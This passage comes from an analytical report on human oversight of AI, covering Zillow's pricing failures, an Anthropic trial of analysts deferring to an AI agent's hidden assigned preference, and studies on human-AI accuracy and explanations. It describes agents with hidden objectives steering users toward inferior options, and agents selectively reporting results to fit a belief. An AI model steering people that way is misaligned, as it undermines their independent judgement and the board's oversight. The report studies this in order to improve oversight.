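The acceptance rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. The expert improves the result by a little over one percentage point whether or not the company raises its offers. That is enough to make the business profitable at the original offers, but with the increase the company buys about twice as many homes and loses money on the average one, however carefully the expert works. If house prices rose about 5% more than forecast before the company resold the homes, the loss would disappear, and managers might conclude that the higher offers had been sound.

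Delays can also use up such a thin margin. The investors' complaint cites a Business Insider estimate that each home cost Zillow about $225 a day to hold. The 7,000 homes Zillow put up for sale were priced at about $400,000 on average. Two percent of that is $8,000, or about five weeks of holding costs.

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, an economic study of iBuyers, found that they earn a spread of about 5% and tend to buy where algorithms price homes accurately. In its model, expansion is hard because an iBuyer has to close quickly to be useful to sellers but needs time to learn what an algorithm misses. Sending out a pricing expert is one way to learn this, and the offers Zillow introduced in February 2021 saved time by skipping that step.

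### Model, market or managers

Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," Barton told investors, as Inman (2021) reported. In its shareholder letter, quoted in Mortgage News Daily's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down*, the company cited a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and an unprecedented rise in prices. It said its forecasts had been too high at some times and too low at others. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, similarly said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models".

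A commentary in GeekWire was more critical of the company, arguing that Zillow knew how accurate its algorithm was in different regions and market conditions, and could have tested it on past sales. It put the Zestimate's average accuracy at about 96% nationally and close to 99% for homes already listed for sale. The national figure implies an average error of about 4%, twice the two-point margin within which Zillow wanted to operate. The 99% figure is less relevant, because an asking price gives the algorithm a strong clue and Zillow was making offers directly to owners. Both figures also concern a home's current value, while Zillow had to predict its price months later.

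The investors blamed the managers, saying they had chosen volume and hidden its effect on prices. Zillow's lawyers replied that changing the pricing models and adding overlays were not really different. They also said Zillow had told investors it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market", and that the company was responding to existing demand in a competitive market.

Zillow had a reasonable case for raising offers. It had earned 5.76% on homes in the second quarter, well above its target range, partly because prices had risen so fast, so it could pay sellers more and still meet its target. But raising offers by 4% to 8% would have reduced that return to between a gain of 1.8% and a loss of 2.2%, even if prices had kept rising at the same pace and repairs had stayed on schedule. That would have left almost no room for forecasting errors at a time when Zillow itself said forecasting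 was unusually hard.

The size of the write-down also points to the overlays. Adding the $304 million back to the inventory at the end of September gives a cost of about $4.06 billion, so Zillow wrote off about 7.5% of what it had spent, which is within the alleged range of the overlays. The match is rough because the inventory includes repair costs and some homes that Zillow bought before the third quarter.

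The most likely explanation combines all three. The model made errors, as any model would, and the market made them larger and harder to predict. Managers then raised offers and bought more homes at the same time, so the errors led to losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. Separating these causes properly would require each home's Zestimate, the expert's recommendation, the overlay and the final sale price.

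### What the pricing experts could no longer change

If the former employees are right, Zillow weakened its experts' influence without forbidding them to disagree with the algorithm. In some markets it made initial offers before any expert had seen the case. Elsewhere, experts could still lower a valuation, but managers then added the overlay. If an expert cut the valuation of a $400,000 home by $10,000, a 6% overlay would then have added about $23,000. A count of overrides would not have revealed this, because experts could have corrected as many valuations as before.

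The overlays were a human intervention. The investors argued that Zillow had credited its algorithms with growth that came from managers' decisions to pay more. Human involvement in pricing had increased, but it was aimed at meeting the purchase target rather than checking the valuations.

Managers also learned about volume sooner than about price. A former data scientist described a dashboard, updated daily, where Zillow Offers executives could track progress towards the purchasing goals. They had to wait months to learn what a home would sell for. An unusually high acceptance rate or the growing queue of unrepaired homes could have shown them sooner that offers were too generous. Acting on either sign required the authority to lower the overlay or stop buying, but the pricing experts could only adjust the valuation of one home at a time.

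## Policy analysts and an AI agent with a randomly assigned preference

Zillow's pricing experts lost influence because managers raised the price after the experts had finished. Reviewers can also lose influence earlier, while an AI system shapes the analysis behind their decision. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the AI system Claude, published a randomised trial of this. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a programme with the help of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task by itself. At each decision, a coin flip set which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this, and they chose the agent's option in 86% of their analytical decisions.

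Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that people who work with such agents usually assume the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions. The trial tested that assumption on questions without a single right answer.

### The cooperative and its decisions

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative, Greenfields, which subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it, and set a threshold of about a 3% to 4% gain in productivity. It did not define productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial. The analysts spent about an hour on the task with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. All had passed a test in causal inference,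 the methods used to estimate a programme's effect.

Each analyst had to make four decisions before reaching a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each decision, and the last column of the table gives a reason for choosing either.

| Decision | Options | Why either is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Members may be short of land, or short of money |
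| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms (difference-in-differences), or compare their levels and adjust for known differences | The first removes differences that stay constant; the second does not assume that both groups were on the same trend |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | The first shows what the service did for its users; the second is closer to what an extension would do |
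| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production | The board may care about the typical member, or about total output |

Suppose the advisers persuade farmers to use more fertiliser. Yield per hectare rises by 6%, but operating costs per hectare rise by 5%, so yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1%. An analyst who judges the service by yield per hectare would tell the board to extend it, and one who uses yield per unit of cost would tell the board to stop it. Neither has made a mistake, because the better measure depends on what the cooperative's members need, and the analyst has to guess that because the board has not said.

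The analysis involved four decisions with two options each, giving 16 possible combinations, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. The fifth decision was what to recommend. The researchers flipped a coin to set the agent's preference on each of the five decisions, and put these preferences into instructions that the analysts could not see. The instructions also told the agent to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

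### How closely the analysts followed

Because a coin had picked the agent's side, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. They agreed 86% of the time. Put another way, they chose a given option roughly 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and roughly 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four such estimates in their analysis plan:

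| What the analyst did | Effect of the agent's preference (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a given option in the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Made a given final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommended a policy that did not fit their own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The last row covers analysts who had formed their own view. They changed sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial. Subtracting the 53 points implies that about 7% changed sides when the agent agreed. In 77% of decisions, however, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

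The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. The trial measured this effect less precisely because it included only 50 recommendations, compared with 200 analytical choices. But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the four earlier choices largely determined the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's preferences on those four choices to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or stopping the service. Their predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's advice on the recommendation and still rely on an estimate that the agent had strongly influenced.

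Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in at least one answer. The 15% figure is limited evidence that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence, because someone justifying a statistical method will normally talk about the method, even if they remember who suggested it. But a board reading these explanations would rarely have learned that the agent was involved.

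People also fail to notice this kind of influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price affected the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not test how the analysts responded to a human colleague arguing for a randomly chosen option, so nobody knows whether they would have resisted a person better.

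### How far the result applies

The researchers used instructions to strengthen the agent's preferences. Without them, an agent might present both options or argue less persistently, so 86% is not an estimate of how often analysts defer in ordinary work. The trial used one task with artificial data, and no real farm depended on the answer. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis.

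The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Early registration prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The delay matters little for the 72-point effect, because no plausible choice of analysis would produce an effect that large if there were no real one. It gives more reason for caution about the 17-point effect, which is close to the usual threshold for significance.

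Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), but a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals with varying skill in data science. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, though they finished less of the task. That task had invalid solutions for an expert to find, whereas both options in the Greenfields analysis were valid, and statistical expertise helps less in choosing between two valid options.

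A coin flip decided which option the agent favored, and the analysts would have heard an equally honest argument for the other option if the coin had landed differently. Had they known this, they would have had no reason to give the agent's preference any weight. Even so, following the agent may not have been a mistake. If both options were defensible, an analyst without a strong view lost no accuracy by accepting either, and saved time. An analyst who heard a good argument may also have had good reason to change sides.

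Other researchers have tested hidden preferences for worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advice on everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The advisers that had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option moved participants' preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and 20 in emotional ones, and most participants still called them helpful. The participants were members of the public making consumer and personal choices, so professional analysts might do better. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that people follow a hidden preference only when it's harmless.

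### Fewer serious flaws with AI

The strongest point in the agent's favour is that analysts who used it made serious errors of method or code in 6% of their analyses, compared with 55% for analysts who worked without AI. They were also faster, taking a median of 65 minutes compared with 90.

The researchers apparently did not randomise this comparison. They recruited 61 analysts, and 新智元 reports that the 11 who worked without AI chose to do so. Analysts who decline to use AI may differ from the rest in skill, habits or how seriously they took the task. The percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses among the 11 done without AI and three among the 50 done with it. A gap that large probably isn't due to chance, but the agent may not have caused all of it.

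Iqbal's results were less favourable. Among people who all used the same agent, those who delegated more of the work completed more of it but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Having an agent may help on average, but delegating too much to it may do harm. Iqbal did not randomly assign how much people delegated either, so weaker analysts may have delegated more.

If the benefit is real, the agent removes errors that a reviewer could have found by checking the code, but it also settles questions that a reviewer would not notice that way. A manager who judges the analyses by their error rate would see only the improvement.

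### Reasons without a visible origin

Unlike the bank employee in the loan example, who saw a score without reasons, the Greenfields analysts had plenty of reasons to examine. They could read the agent's code, ask it questions and understand the answers, and they had the training to judge them. None of Burrell's obstacles, such as a calculation too complex to follow, prevented them from understanding the argument for a given option.

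The analysts could not see that the agent had a preference before it looked at the data, or where that preference came from. The bias lay in which reasons the agent selected, so each reason could be true and relevant and pass an individual check. KIberblick quotes the researchers' explanation that the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

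The catch rate does not apply here because the agent's recommendations were not wrong. The analysts could have detected every error in a test and still followed the agent's randomly assigned preference.

A second reviewer who reads only the finished report is in an even worse position. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four research questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received the same data as its opponents, fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two sides obtained nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened as the agents chose what to try next, and again when they selected a result to report. Two agents in the immigration study found a similar negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as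 evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and fitted other models.

Miao and colleagues then checked the 160 analyses for serious errors of method. Another AI model found none in 86% of them, and it passed the two sides at similar rates. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields also reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the analyses. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so their approval does not prove the analyses were good, but it indicates that a conventional review would have stopped few of them.

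Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* and got a different result. Agents given an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods, but their estimates and conclusions did not shift on average. These agents did not have to search through ten rounds and pick a single winner, which may explain the difference. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results had a much larger effect. It raised the share of one agent's reports that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed almost the same. A reader could catch that kind of bias by checking the numbers against the conclusion, because the agent had left out its rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

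### Formal and real authority

The management scholar Nicolai Foss has used the Anthropic trial to explain how someone can approve a decision without controlling it. Heil (2026) summarises his essay in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. Foss borrows the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which is effective control over it. A manager may have the right to approve an investment, but if a subordinate has gathered and analysed all the information, the manager will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes. This can be sensible when the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same things.

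At Greenfields the analyst had the right to choose the method, but in most cases the agent's preference determined the choice. The board had formal authority over the advisory service, but it would have relied on an analyst who had relied on the agent. Foss notes that an AI agent is not a subordinate with interests of its own in the usual sense. This removes some familiar problems but also some safeguards, such as a manager's ability to discount advice from a colleague who is known to always favour expansion.

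According to Foss, a reviewer needs the expertise to recognise a questionable recommendation, independent judgement, and effective authority, which includes enough time and freedom from pressure to approve. Zillow's pricing experts mainly lacked effective authority. The Greenfields analysts had passed a test of expertise and could choose any option they liked, so the trial mostly tests their independence. An analyst who adopts the agent's assumptions at the start can review the rest conscientiously and still provide little scrutiny.

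Foss thinks people may sometimes be right to follow the agent, since it may point them to a better assumption, and that some decisions may be better left to AI altogether. His distinction between formal and real authority is most useful for finding out who controls a decision now. An organisation chart shows who has formal authority, but finding out who has real authority requires changing the advice, as the coin flips did, and seeing whether the decision changes with it.

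### False consensus among teams that use one model

Organisations often look for agreement among several teams studying the same question, but that agreement is informative only if the teams could have reached different conclusions. In additional simulations, the Anthropic researchers ran the agent 123 times without an assigned preference. It chose the same combination of options in 91% of the runs, even though every decision had a defensible alternative.

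Suppose three departments analyse the Greenfields data separately, and analysts without AI would split evenly on how to measure productivity. The chance that all three choose the same measure is 25%. Now give each department the same agent with the same preference, and assume that each analyst follows it 86% of the time. The chance that all three agree becomes

0.86³ + 0.14³ ≈ 0.64

Agreement is now more than twice as likely, although the departments have no more evidence than before. The figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because it uses the follow rate from agents instructed to argue for one side. But even a weaker influence would push all the departments in the same direction. Foss therefore recommends distinguishing the number of people who approved a decision from the number of independent evaluations behind it.

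Alizadeh and colleagues found much more variety, so agents do not always settle on one standard analysis. They ran two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each on the immigration question, which 73 teams of human researchers had already studied. Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams'. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many models as Codex, and no model from either agent exactly matched a human one.

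The two findings can both be right. In the immigration task, agents were encouraged to try many statistical models, and Claude Code averaged 53 per run. The Greenfields analysis required one choice at each decision, and an agent that can produce dozens of alternatives may still put the same one first. Using different AI models in different departments would help somewhat, since Claude Code and Codex favoured different statistical techniques. But when the task required combining several survey questions into one scale, both differed from the human teams in the same direction.

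### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The Greenfields analysts had learned their methods before the trial. Foss asks how junior analysts will learn to compare methods if they routinely accept an agent's choice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Automation takes over routine work and leaves people responsible when something unusual happens, but people acquire and keep the skills they need for those situations by doing routine work.

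Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at oversight. An agent produces intermediate steps faster than a person can read them and asks for approval so often that users stop paying attention. With less practice, users become worse at judging the work. The authors also warn of a feedback loop in which training on inattentive overseers' responses reinforces the problem.

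Most of this is argument, drawn from research on older forms of automation and some early evidence on AI. Researchers have observed experienced programmers treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they do not show that the programmers had become less skilled. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this evidence initial, and writing an essay differs considerably from reviewing a statistical analysis. The Anthropic trial can't show whether analysts lose skill, because each spent only about an hour with the agent. A proper test would have some analysts work with an agent and others work without one for months or years, then assess both groups without an agent.

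The law professor Thomas Smith makes a version of the argument that applies even when the AI is the better judge. His essay, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), accepts that following better advice is often rational. But doing so throughout a career may erode people's ability to control the system, especially where an institution demands a justification only from those who depart from the recommendation. Telling staff to think for themselves would not help much, since each decision to follow the advice was sound. Changing which decisions they have to justify might help more. The boards mentioned earlier that must give reasons for *following* an AI recommendation reverse the usual incentive, although nobody has shown that this preserves their skill.

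The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a similar worry about the training of scientists, again without measuring the effect.

### Asking first, arguing both sides and other remedies

The Anthropic researchers suggest that an agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own. Judging by the trial's figures, this would probably help only a little. If analysts state a view first, the agent's randomly assigned preference would match theirs half the time, and about 93% of those analysts would keep their view. In the other half, 60% would switch to the agent's option. Overall, analysts would choose the agent's option about three quarters of the time, compared with 86% in the trial. This assumes that analysts who are asked for a view would hold it as firmly as those who volunteered one, but people who answer only because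 they must may change their minds more easily. Trials with doctors have tested the same order on questions that have a right answer. Even if few analysts resist, the organisation would have a record of their initial views and could count how often the agent changed their minds.

The agent could instead present the best argument for each option. This more directly addresses the problem in the trial, where analysts mostly heard one side. It depends on the agent making both arguments equally well, and an agent with a preference might not. Turner, a data scientist, proposes standing instructions that require the agent to identify each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Analysts could write these instructions today, but Turner offers no test of whether they reduce deference.

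Experience with other forms of advice suggests that such designs should be tested before people rely on them. In an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared people who had no AI, people who could click for advice, people who saw advice by default and people whose AI encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce well-known biases, but the effect varied with the AI's design and the bias.

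Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system. Both proposals suit reviewers who have to stop errors. An override test would have helped less at Greenfields, where the analysts could already choose the other option but seldom saw a reason to.

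For a problem of that size, the analyst could have the agent run all 16 combinations and show the board how the estimate changes. Miao and colleagues have developed a broader method that uses agents to sample many reasonable analyses and calculates how extreme the reported result is among them. When they applied it to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. The method depends on agents to decide which analyses are reasonable, so their blind spots could affect its results.

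Showing all 16 results would also leave the board to define productivity, as it should. If the service passes on yield per hectare but fails on yield per unit of cost, the board has to say which measure it meant. In the trial, the analyst guessed for the board, and the coin flip that set the AI's preference usually determined the guess.

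## What 106 laboratory experiments found, and whether explanations help

The Greenfields decisions had no right answers, so that trial could show that analysts followed the agent but not whether they caught its mistakes. Most laboratory experiments on people and AI use tasks with known answers, such as spotting a fake hotel review or estimating the price of a flat. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In the main experiments, explanations have mostly made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would close the performance gap, since a reviewer who can see the system's reasons should find it easier to spot a bad one.

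### The pooled result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers its search returned, 74 qualified. To qualify, a paper had to report an original experiment in which people and an AI system worked on a task together, and it had to measure how well the people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several versions of a task or scored it in several ways.

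Effect sizes here are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. This puts accuracy, error and quality ratings on a single scale. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means one group scored 2.3 points lower than the other on average.

On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. They therefore showed augmentation but not synergy. The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals were more likely to publish experiments that showed a gain. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

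| Combination compared with the better of human or AI alone | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

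Only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, so the average gain on these tasks could be due to chance. But the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person who creates something with AI can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. In company strategy, drafting a plan for entering a market resembles the creation tasks, while approving the plan resembles the decision tasks, where the losses occurred.

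Only three experiments divided the task in advance so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

### Fake reviews and birds

The largest difference in the table is between cases where the human was better alone and cases where the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI of the same accuracy for different tasks. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, sometimes with a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. One task was to identify fake hotel reviews, and another was to classify pictures of birds.

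| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Change from people alone (percentage points) | +14 | +9 |
| Change from the better party alone (percentage points) | −4 | +9 |

Out of every 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone judged about 730 correctly, and people using the AI judged about 690 correctly. People overrode about 40 more correct predictions than wrong ones. If they corrected 40% of the AI's 270 errors (108), they also overrode 148 of its 730 correct predictions, a false-override rate of about 20%.

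In the bird task, people added 170 correct answers to the AI's 730. They must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also overrode any of its correct predictions.

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. People who identify fake reviews with 55% accuracy do little better than chance, so their disagreement with the AI is weak evidence that it is wrong. But an employer who only compared staff with and without the AI would think the review task had gone better, because accuracy rose by 14 points there and by nine in the bird task.

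AI systems have become much more capable since mid-2023, and they may now be more accurate than people on many tasks where people used to do better. If so, the pooled results suggest that giving a person the final say would lower accuracy on average. This prediction comes from older experiments and assumes that people have not also become better at spotting the AI's errors.

### What the average leaves out

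The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

The entry conditions also excluded most strategic decisions, because researchers can rarely score how managers alone, an AI alone and the two together would each have done. Most of the experiments used tasks that researchers can score quickly, such as classifying images or predicting house prices. Few could have used language models as capable as today's.

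The comparison with the better party is also a strict test, because it assumes that the organisation knows which party is better. With the hotel reviews, an organisation that chose between the person and the AI at random would expect an accuracy of 64%, five percentage points below the combination. A board facing a strategic decision usually can't find out which is better, so combining the two at least protects it from relying entirely on the worse one. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person may also be worth including if they prevent rare but very damaging errors.

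### Feedback and learning

The experiments may have underestimated people by giving them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues examined how the experiments in the same 74 papers were designed in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026). Typically, participants attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without finding out whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer.

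Their reanalysis compared effect sizes with and without feedback. The intervals below are credible intervals, ranges that probably contain the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | *g* against the better party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
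| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Only the last of these results is clearly different from zero. When people had explanations, feedback made an estimated difference of 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, it made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to find out how reliable the AI is. This makes sense, since someone who learns that four out of ten confident explanations were wrong has a reason to read the next one more carefully.

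But none of the experiments varied feedback at random, so something else about the ten papers could explain their better results. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues tested people on beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which makes synergy easier to achieve. Participants did just as well without explanations, so the explanations can't be the reason for the synergy. Berger and colleagues checked whether any single characteristic recorded in the original meta-analysis could account for the better results across the ten papers, and the direction stayed the same each time.

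Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. If feedback makes explanations useful, it is unwise to rely on them for strategic decisions, where feedback is often late or noisy.

### What an explanation shows

Most experiments on explanations have tested one of these types, shown here for a credit decision:

- **Feature weights** show how much each piece of information raised or lowered the result. The bank employee might see that income added 20 points and missed payments took away 35. For a text, the system can highlight the words that counted most.
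- **Example-based explanations** show similar past cases, such as three earlier applicants with comparable finances and whether they repaid.
- **Written explanations** give reasons in sentences, as a colleague would.

With a complex model, the explanation is usually an estimate too. LIME, a common method, fits a much simpler model to the complex model's behaviour around one case and reports the simpler model's weights. The employee then reads an approximation of the calculation, which may leave out what made this case go wrong. Developers can avoid this problem by using a model simple enough to show in full, such as a short points system.

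Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. But they compared experiments that also differed in many other ways, so experiments that randomly assign people to see an explanation or not are a better test.

### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. In each study, the AI alone was more accurate than people with the AI, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their results, even an uninformative explanation. The researchers therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people online. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations,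 either highlighted words or, for the law-school questions, written arguments.

On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, higher than either alone. Those who also saw the words behind the AI's answer reached 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Explanations tended to increase accuracy when the AI was right and decrease it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

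Better explanations did not solve this. Bansal and colleagues had one of the researchers pick the most convincing phrases by hand, in case poor automatic highlights had held people back. They also showed the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on the doubtful cases, as intended, but they weren't significantly more accurate, because rejecting an answer only helps someone who can find the right one. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked version called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, so a company that judged explanations by a staff survey would probably keep them.

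More recent systems have produced a similar result. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Written explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Their decisions became more accurate, but the AI was right in 75% of cases, so anything that made people follow it more often would tend to improve their accuracy.

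Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the AI more. When they conflicted, people behaved as if they hadn't seen the conflict. The researchers had selected the cars so that agreement did not predict whether the AI was right. In ordinary use, agreement may be a sign of accuracy. If so, relying more on the AI when the verdicts agree would be more sensible than it was in this experiment, and ignoring conflicts would be a more serious mistake.

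### Models that hide nothing

An organisation could remove opacity by using a model that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the whole formula, including that each bathroom added $350,000, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and its predictions were the same in every version.

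People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its price.

The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it did not account for this unusual combination. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. Two of their other experiments support this. The disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared when people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and essentially disappeared when a message warned them about the unusual combination of rooms.

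The formula was very useful to the researchers, who could see that it would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms and used this to design the test. So an engineer who inspects a readable model before deployment may find faults that a reviewer who sees one case at a time will miss, and can also check whether the model uses information that the law forbids. These are good reasons to prefer a readable model, but they concern people who audit the system rather than the person who approves each recommendation.

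The participants were members of the public, and the unusual apartments tested only one type of error. An estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately, whether or not the formula was shown.

### When explanations make checking easier

Explanations have helped in some experiments. *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 paper on tutoring, cites one in which causal explanations helped people recognise that the AI was unreliable when it was wrong. The paper also reports that people are more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations contradict each other. Mishra and colleagues cite similar evidence that inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. In these cases readers could see a fault in the explanation, which they could not do if the explanation of a wrong answer were fluent and consistent.

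Bansal and colleagues also found one exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, highlighting its reasons made people about 5% more accurate. Most people could already judge those reviews correctly without help, so the highlighted words may have made the AI's mistakes easier to spot.

Both patterns suggest that an explanation helps if it lets people check the answer easily. According to research reviewed by Mishra and colleagues, people's reliance on AI depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation. For example, if a credit system reports that an applicant missed three payments in March, the employee can check the bank statement. But the employee has no record to check if the system reports that the applicant's postcode lowered the score by 12 points.

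Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, examined how people use evidence when it is easy to check. They gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and asked them to decide whether to use each verdict or request more research. The two documents behind each verdict were one click away on the same screen. Participants named the documents as their most useful source, regardless of whether the AI was right or whether it was certain. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to outside websites, and they opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

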